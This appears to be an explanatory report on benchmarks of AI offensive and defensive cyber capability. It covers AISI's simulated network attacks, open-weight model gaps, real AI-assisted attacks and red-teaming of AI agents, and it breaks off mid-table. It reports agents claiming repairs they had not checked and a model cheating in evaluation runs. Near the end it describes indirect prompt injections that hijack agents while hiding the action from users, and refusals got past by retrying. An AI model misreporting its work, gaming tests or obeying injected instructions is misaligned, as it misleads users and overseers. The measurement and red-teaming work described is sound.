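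A company that wants to repair its software also has to find the flaws and show which ones matter. CyberGym-E2E tests this defensive work with 920 known flaws in 139 open-source projects. In the easier setting, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and only has to write a repair. In the full setting, it receives only the software and the tools to build it, and must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it without breaking anything that worked. The table gives the results with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task, and for Opus 4.6 also without the cost limit.

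| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired a flaw it was shown | 87.1% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| Found and triggered a flaw | 67.9% | 47.4% | 39.7% | 66.3% |
| Also repaired it and passed the software's own tests | 65.9% | 43.8% | 37.9% | 62.6% |
| Also removed the flaw on record | 22.2% | 20.5% | 15.7% | 26.2% |

The agents had far more trouble finding flaws than repairing them. Once GPT-5.4 had triggered a flaw, it produced a repair that passed the tests 97% of the time (65.9/67.9). The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports a similar pattern for programs that control money on the Ethereum blockchain. Hints about a flaw's location raised the rate of successful repairs from 39% to 94% and of successful exploits from 63% to 96%, so getting better at finding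 flaws would help both attackers and defenders.

The last row of the table is low because agents often repaired a flaw other than the one on record. This is still useful, and Shi and colleagues count it as a success. But the agents did not necessarily discover hundreds of unknown flaws, because old versions of software contain many flaws that developers have since repaired.

Passing the tests also does not guarantee a good repair. A small share of the repairs only added a check at the point where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in place. Some agents claimed to have repaired a flaw without checking whether they had. Shi and colleagues conclude that people should review an agent's repairs before using them.

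Defence is harder to score than attack because an exploit can be judged by whether it works, but a repair that stops one exploit may leave other routes open or disable a feature that users need. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 250 tasks based on flaws planted in real software. The agent must repair each flaw without being told its type or how many places it affects. A repair passes only if it blocks all the prepared exploits and the software still works. CyberGym-E2E covers only memory errors, while CWE-bench also includes faults in areas such as passwords and access rights.

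Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate per attempt on CWE-bench, 67.1%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64.2%. Over four attempts per task, Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks and at least once on 182, while Opus 5.5 succeeded every time on 132 and at least once on 198. Astra's consistency would be useful to a company that applies repairs automatically, while a company that can check each repair and try again would get more from Opus 5.5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also counted attempts blocked by a safety filter as failures, so a filter meant to stop attackers can lower a model's score for defence.

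Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build AI agents that can attack, because safeguards on commercial models will not stop criminals who run their own models. They propose confining these agents to closely monitored test networks and using what is learned to train other agents that can only defend. One objection is that any such agent, or the methods behind it, could leak or be copied. The case for building them is strongest for software developers, who can use an agent to find flaws in their own code before they release it and attackers get a copy.

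That advantage shrinks once the software is in use. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while the defender has to repair all of them and get every user to install the update. The update can also help the attacker, since the agents in CyberBinGym built exploits by comparing software before and after a repair. If agents get faster at this, users will have less time to install each update before an attack.

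## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks

An exploit for one flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a company's whole network. The attacker still has to get from the first machine to the valuable ones and recover from dead ends, which can take a skilled person days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two ways of measuring how much of this work a model can do alone. It estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a multi-step attack.

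### From human hours to a time horizon

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI calculates time horizons from a set of self-contained tasks, each of which requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on all the tasks and records how often they succeed. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI can estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, mainly 80%.

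METR, a research non-profit, estimates horizons for software engineering in a similar way. It fits a logistic curve like the one Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for ability, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

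t = h / 4^(1/β).

If a model solves half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 but only 15 minutes when β is 0.5. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the set. The model itself may take more or less time. Results also vary widely between individual tasks, since models fail at some that experts do quickly and easily complete others that experts find hard.

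The estimate also depends on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI deliberately keeps the limit low and uses a simple harness, because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. A fixed limit also makes models from different years comparable. However, the horizons understate what a model can do with more tokens. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects that models would improve further with more. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the low limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

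### Eight months, then less than five

To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each point in time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

2^(m/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. The later estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

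AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period. The two organisations use different tasks, so the similar figures are evidence that the fast growth is not specific to AISI's tasks. The figures are not fully independent, however, because both organisations test many of the leading models and measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

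Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after February, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks on which it sometimes fails. Six solved tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all eight-hour tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random (0.61^6). The six tasks alone therefore can't establish that a model is 80% reliable at that length or rule out a horizon of several weeks. AISI has few human timings for these tasks, and it left open whether the two models' results were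 an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show that scoring rules can matter even more than the choice of tasks. The model's estimated horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which it had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference that would take more than a year and a half of growth at a doubling time of 4.2 months. Anyone comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with another model therefore has to check that the testers treated cheating the same way for both.

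### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A time horizon measured on separate tasks leaves out the work of connecting them. AISI's early hacking tests were adapted capture-the-flag puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute moved on to ranges, which are simulated networks, because the puzzles were too simple, too unlike real networks, and included little of the monitoring that defenders do.

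AISI says experts built each of the early ranges as a network with a chain of weaknesses, each leading to the next. The attack begins just after the intruder has gained access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

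Long chains of steps are hard to complete because small failure rates accumulate. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a model had one try at each, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete the whole attack only 3% of the time (0.9^32). It would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to complete the attack 30% of the time, and about 98% to complete it 60% of the time. In practice a model can go back and try again, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, the effect helps explain why models that perform similarly on single tasks can differ widely on a range, and why a modest improvement can greatly raise the share of attacks that succeed.

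In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated network attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

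The increase from three to six could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good and solved nine of the 20 attempts between them, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. But the later checkpoint also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. Together, the two results make a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that abilities can jump without any new product, so a test done before a model's release can be out of date soon afterwards.

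No one was defending either range. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that the ranges lacked defensive tools and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could therefore conclude only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, poorly defended networks it already had access to.

A planted route also makes a range easier because it guarantees that a solution exists and that each step along the route brings the attacker closer to it. A real intruder has no such guarantee and has to decide when to abandon an approach.

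### A network without a planted route

AISI built Zero Energy to remove that guarantee. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, helped review its security. Designing, building and securing it took five months.

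The network has separate areas for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, reserves a workstation for administrators and runs software on each machine to look for malicious activity. Nobody deliberately built in a route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review found no complete route either.

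Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research area, which it could prove by recovering one specific secret. AISI told the models the goal but not how to reach it.

The institute published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. It had tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

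| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A computing infrastructure fault unrelated to the attack cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines, including Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also corrects reports that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. The people spent those months building and securing the network, and nobody timed human experts attacking it.

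GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost less than half as much, but the results do not show that it is more reliable. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or 78%, for 12 successes in 12 runs, and 76% for 11 in 11.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the token limit AISI sets for its time-horizon measurements. Under that limit, the model would probably have scored zero, and AISI would have learned nothing about its ability to attack a network like this one.

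GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the most surprising result in the table, because Sol had the best score of any model on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, when The Decoder reported AISI's earlier tests. A model can evidently be very good at following a chain of prepared weaknesses and still fail when it has to find its own route. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The scores of 0% and 100% may also exaggerate the difference between Sol and the Astra models, because a test that counts only complete attacks gives the same score to a model that nearly succeeded and one that hardly began.

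The Astra models' methods are another clue to the difference. According to Help Net Security's account of the institute's technical report, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, built or repaired their own tools, and combined what they had learned on different machines. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its ranges before. It matters because defenders can prepare for known techniques by closing the weaknesses those techniques depend on, but it is harder to prepare for techniques that an attacker works out during the attack.

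### What the test conditions change

All three models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, and presumably all benefited from the test's other weaknesses. So these conditions can't easily explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol did not. But they matter when using the result to predict attacks on real companies.

The most awkward condition was a misconfigured router that accidentally let the models reach internal systems directly. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The models still had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute describing this as a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network.

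Repeating the test does not reduce this problem, because the same router error was present every time. Zero Energy therefore provides no evidence that the models can break into such a network from the outside, though it is still good evidence of what they can do once inside. The comparison with The Last Ones is also still valid, since that range deliberately gave the attacker initial access. Real attackers often have such access, for instance because an employee opened a malicious attachment or another criminal sold it to them.

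A more serious limitation is that no person or AI system watched for alerts and responded to them, although automatic protection ran on the machines. In a real company, a security team might have disconnected a machine or reset a password partway through the attack. A model that can trigger any number of alerts without consequences has an easier task than one that must go unnoticed for 15 hours.

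Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra separately, found little progress in evading detection. On its smaller tasks testing this skill, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. If these tasks are a fair guide, the newer model is much better at getting through defences but hardly any better at hiding. Good monitoring might then stop many of its attacks, if somebody acts on the alerts quickly. A team that checked its alerts once a day would see them at most once before GPT-6.2 Astra's median run ended.

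Irregular also concluded that the abilities it had observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, but the term has no fixed standard, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. AISI had switched off one important Windows protection for stored login details because it did not work well in the simulation. The network's software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so it was more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Many real companies are at least that far behind on updates, though a very careful one would not be.

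The size of the network could have helped or hindered the models. The network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems of the kind that accumulate in a large company, all of which give an attacker more places to look for a weakness. But a larger network also takes longer to explore and has more dead ends. Most companies now depend on cloud services to manage their users' accounts, and Zero Energy did not test attacks on these.

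Finally, 23 successful runs on one network don't establish what share of other networks the models could compromise. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gives an informal estimate in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Help Net Security, he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that one reason is that Zero Energy may be better protected than many of those networks. Haigh also warns that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

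### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Thesis9 quotes the institute as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling". As in its other tests, AISI did not try every way of improving the models' performance, and guidance from a human expert might have raised it further. The models also had no Internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI gives the new behaviour as a further reason to think the models can do more than the test showed.

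GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so testers also cannot tell from this test where its limit is. A network twice as hard might have stopped it completely or only slowed it down. The six longest tasks in the time-horizon set had the same problem, and in both cases testers need harder tests to find where the model starts to fail.

However, the Zero Energy result sets a minimum only for the task the model did, which was attacking a small network from within when nobody was responding. It does not show how well the model could break in from outside or avoid a security team, or what a criminal would achieve with the public version of the model. AISI also did not measure how much the model helps human attackers.

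The evidence is strong within those limits. The accidental head start made the test easier than AISI had intended, and the lack of a security team made it easier than attacking a well-defended company. But the models still had to work out how to gain control of the research systems in a network that specialists had spent months securing.

### Tests that age while they are being built

Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Two did so the first time the institute used it, including GPT-6 Astra, released in September. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by Geo News, says the speed of progress surprised the institute. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

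The institute's own doubling time explains part of the difficulty. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by a factor of 2.1 in the five months it took to build the range. If designers aim for twice the length of task that the best model can manage, new models will have caught up by the time they finish. They have to aim well beyond that, but then all existing models would fail, so designers cannot use them to check how hard the test is. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

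The two Astra models have already saturated Zero Energy, although they still differ in time and cost. The range remains useful for other developers' models, which AISI plans to test on it. The next version will isolate the parts of the network more strictly and offer two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. If a model succeeds from the inside but fails from the outside, AISI will know that getting in is the obstacle.

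## Open-weight models and what attackers can already do

Almost no attacker could repeat the Zero Energy attack, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI measured what the model can do when nothing restrains it, but what an attacker can do with it also depends on access. For most attackers, a restricted model's score is therefore a forecast of what they may be able to do once a similar model becomes available to them.

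Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its score shows what attackers can do now. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because someone with the weights can often reverse it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

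Attackers can sometimes use restricted models through jailbreaks or stolen accounts. Open-weight models are free to download but can be expensive to run. *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI's model of the same name has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most attackers would need to rent servers or pay a hosting company.

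### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure the gap, AISI finds the closed model with the score closest to an open-weight model's and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published results for V4-Pro and for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Each model had five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suit someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience.

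GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

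That range overstates V4-Pro's ability. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few test networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The short tasks provide stronger evidence. When AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

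A gap in months doesn't directly measure a gap in ability. If the time horizons of the best closed models double every 4.7 months, a model that trails by g months can manage tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(g/4.7).

This factor is 1.8 to 2.8 for a gap of 4 to 7 months, and 2.4 to 4.4 for a gap of 6 to 10 months. If closed models start to improve faster, the same gap in months will mean a larger difference in ability.

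A newer estimate of the gap is slightly higher. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matches the score the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's method differs from AISI's, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it immediately. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

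Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from intermediate steps. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the flaws are a fair sample of their kind, 41 failures put a 95% upper bound of about 7% on Kimi K3's rate of achieving that outcome.

The institutes also combine each model's results into an overall cyber score, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it 91% of the time if it had 400 more points. Kimi K3's overall score has wider error bars than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Because there are only 41 tasks, the usual formula gives an interval of up to 14 percentage points either side of Kimi K3's 32%. Its gap to the leading American models is far too large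 to be due to chance, but its lead of 8 percentage points over GLM-5.2 might be.

Other tests make that lead more credible. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before. Kimi K3 had no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, a harder set.

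AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, but Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym task. A criminal choosing between the public versions may therefore find a weaker model that attempts the attacks more useful than a stronger one whose safeguards block them.

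### Testing the gap as a forecast

Claude Mythos Preview first solved The Last Ones in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimated, one of them should have solved it between August and November. Kimi K3 solved it in July, in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot AI had not yet published the model's weights when the institutes announced the result on 23 July, but it planned to do so within days. The gap was therefore about three months, slightly shorter than AISI's estimate, which was published while AISI was still waiting to test Kimi K3.

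However, one success in ten is weak evidence against the method. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten attempts, which would have left the forecast open. It also had not caught up with Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts even in its first test. The date of a first success depends on luck and on how many attempts the testers make. A better forecast would predict when an open-weight model will reach a given success rate, such as solving the range in at least 3 of 10 attempts.

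The gap also depends on the test. Mythos Preview had gained full control on 21 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws in the spring, with occasional human hints, while Kimi K3 did so on none. So a model can be three months behind at completing a prepared network attack once, but much further behind at writing browser exploits. AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

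The way developers train open-weight models could also change the gap. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that American security agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and three others of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the agencies are right, abilities may spread quickly once the public can use a closed model, but more slowly where its filters block the relevant answers. This might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at exploits than at network attacks, although the published tests can't confirm it.

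If the same gap holds for Zero Energy, an open-weight model would solve it between January and April 2027, counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Kimi K3's early success on The Last Ones is a reason to prepare for January. But a solution may not arrive even by April, because Zero Energy has no prepared route to follow and Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploit on ExploitBench.

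### Attacks on record

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had misused the company's Claude model in an espionage campaign. *Cyber Brief (November 2025)* (2025), from CERT-EU, the service that protects European Union institutions, links the campaign to China and says it targeted thirty organisations, a count that includes any failed break-ins. Claude is a closed model, so the attackers did not need open weights. Most recorded uses of AI by attackers at the time were more modest. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) observed attackers in late 2025 using it mainly to carry out reconnaissance, deceive victims and write malicious software faster.

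By the autumn of 2026 attackers also had a ready-made harness called ARTEX, an open-source program published in July. It coordinates AI agents during an intrusion and works with whichever model the user connects. Its developer says it was meant only for authorised security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that, according to an FBI notice of 13 November, attackers had used it since at least August and had sometimes gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. They mostly connected Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI attributes to a balance of ability, low cost and a lack of visible safeguards.

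Press accounts of the notice differ on what one figure counts. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise of a backup service enabled access to more than 2,250 customer organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says the number refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. The notice also describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people.

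Three public bodies disclosed AI-assisted attacks in November. The table draws on Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

| Target | What officials stated | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
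| European Commission | Attackers misused a publicly available AI tool; the Commission took several applications offline | The tool, the attackers and the systems affected |
| Canada's foreign ministry | Attackers breached an online system for export permits, apparently with AI-enabled tools | The attackers and whether they took any data |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | AI tools enabled an attack that disrupted online services; no evidence so far of lost customer data | The tools, the methods and the attackers |

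Politico reported that the Commission's attackers had used ARTEX. AP's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) says Politico also reported that the attack lasted at least ten days and affected salary and timesheet databases. The Commission declined to confirm those details. CERT-EU had said in early November that similar attacks on EU bodies very probably involved ARTEX. CERT-EU's statement makes Politico's report plausible, but it isn't a public finding about the attack on the Commission.

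In the British case, LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, based his conclusion on "the speed and nature of the activity". Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since conventional attack software is also fast. Burnham also referred to further investigation, but the government had not published its findings.

Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) counts the Canadian breach and the attack on the Commission among "a string of cyberattacks on Western governments". Canada's statement did not link its breach to the European or British attacks, and an AFP report in The Jakarta Post calls the three separate. Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX, but the tool is public, so its use doesn't show who carried out a particular attack.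 None of the three governments named the model involved or said how much of the work people had done.

According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen since September exploited familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. ExploitBench measures the ability to write difficult exploits for a well-maintained browser, so Kimi K3's failure there is weak evidence that a company with a forgotten supplier portal is safe. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective on such systems. The Last Ones does not cover this risk either, because its attack begins after the intruder has entered the network.

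### Money, skill and defence

An attacker with many targets may care more about price than about peak ability. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro would cost less per success on any task where it succeeded more than one seventy-first as often as Opus, but extra attempts don't help on a task it cannot do at all.

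Some attackers use stolen login keys to run commercial models without paying. In October and early November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents searching for such keys, and stolen keys were used to run further searches. Amazon had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, but could not verify the agents' reports of success on other systems.

Evidence on how much skill an attacker still needs is mixed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that skill largely determines what attackers gain from AI, and that beginners produce working tools but lack the expertise to take them further. Intrinsec, a French security company, describes an operator with little expertise who compromised about fifteen companies by giving an AI agent vague instructions such as "get a shell" (obtain command-line access). Both accounts can be right if those companies were easy targets, because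 AI may let a beginner carry out ordinary intrusions but not difficult ones. A test in which the model works alone doesn't measure how much the model helps a beginner, or how much a skilled person could add by correcting it when it gets stuck.

The abilities an attacker needs depend on the attacker's motive. The FBI warns that ARTEX generates conspicuous traffic that may set off alerts. A thief who needs only three hours in a network may accept that risk, but a spy who wants to stay for months probably would not. If a benchmark gives noisy and quiet tools the same score for reaching the target, its results don't show which tools are suited to theft and which to espionage.

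Defenders can use the same models. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that the service has built its own AI system for testing networks. Model refusals can hinder defensive work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that lets vetted defenders do more. For sensitive work, open-weight models have the advantage that an organisation can run them on its own machines without sending data to the developer.

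DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of testing AI in its own cyber defence, cautions that simulated environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. One difference is that organisations keep changing real networks. If a defender finds and repairs a flaw before an attacker runs the same model, an attack that relies on that flaw will fail, even though the model's benchmark score is unchanged. Finding the flaw first only helps if the organisation has the staff to repair it.

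## AIRTBench and AI systems that attack other AI systems

An organisation that uses AI agents gives attackers a new target. Agents read emails, web pages and files that outsiders can write, so attackers can hide instructions in them, a technique called indirect prompt injection, and can use AI to find out which instructions work. Researchers therefore measure both how well AI systems resist attacks and how well they attack other AI systems. They report both as success rates, so the two are easy to confuse.

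### Attacker skill and target robustness

The success rate of an attack depends on both the attacker and the target. Under Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula for ability, the rate stays the same if the attacker's ability and the target's difficulty rise equally. Testers therefore have to hold one constant to learn about the other.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants varied greatly in skill, but they did not know which model they were attacking, and most models faced between 130 and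 160 of them, so the ranking mostly reflects differences between the models, not between their attackers.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) instead compares attackers, namely people and GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. On a copy of the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Skill may not explain the whole gap. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, that the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack untested, and much better when it could try its attacks on the target first. They also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

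People who test a model before release need to know how strong the attacker was, because a model that withstands a weak attacker may fail against a better one. OpenAI says human red-teaming is too slow to keep up with new models and produces too few examples to train them on. People who expect criminals to automate their attacks can use an AI's skill as an attacker to estimate how much of the work it could do for them, and at what price.

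### Seventy challenges and a flag for each

The American company Dreadnode runs a website where people practise attacking AI systems. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) turns 70 of the site's challenges into a test for language models. The model receives the same description and starter code as a human competitor and cannot see how the target works inside. It writes and runs Python code until it finds the flag or reaches 100 steps. The website checks the flag, so no judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded.

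The largest group, with 20 challenges, covers prompt injection. Another 14 involve analysing data, and 12 require an input that a classifier mislabels. Five cover model inversion (recovering information that a model has learned) and five cover system exploitation (attacking the software around a model). The rest cover subjects such as copying a model or tampering with its data.

Nearly every model had ten attempts at each challenge. The table gives results for six of the twelve models.

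| Model | Challenges solved at least once, of 70 | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 (61%) | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 (56%) | 34.3% |
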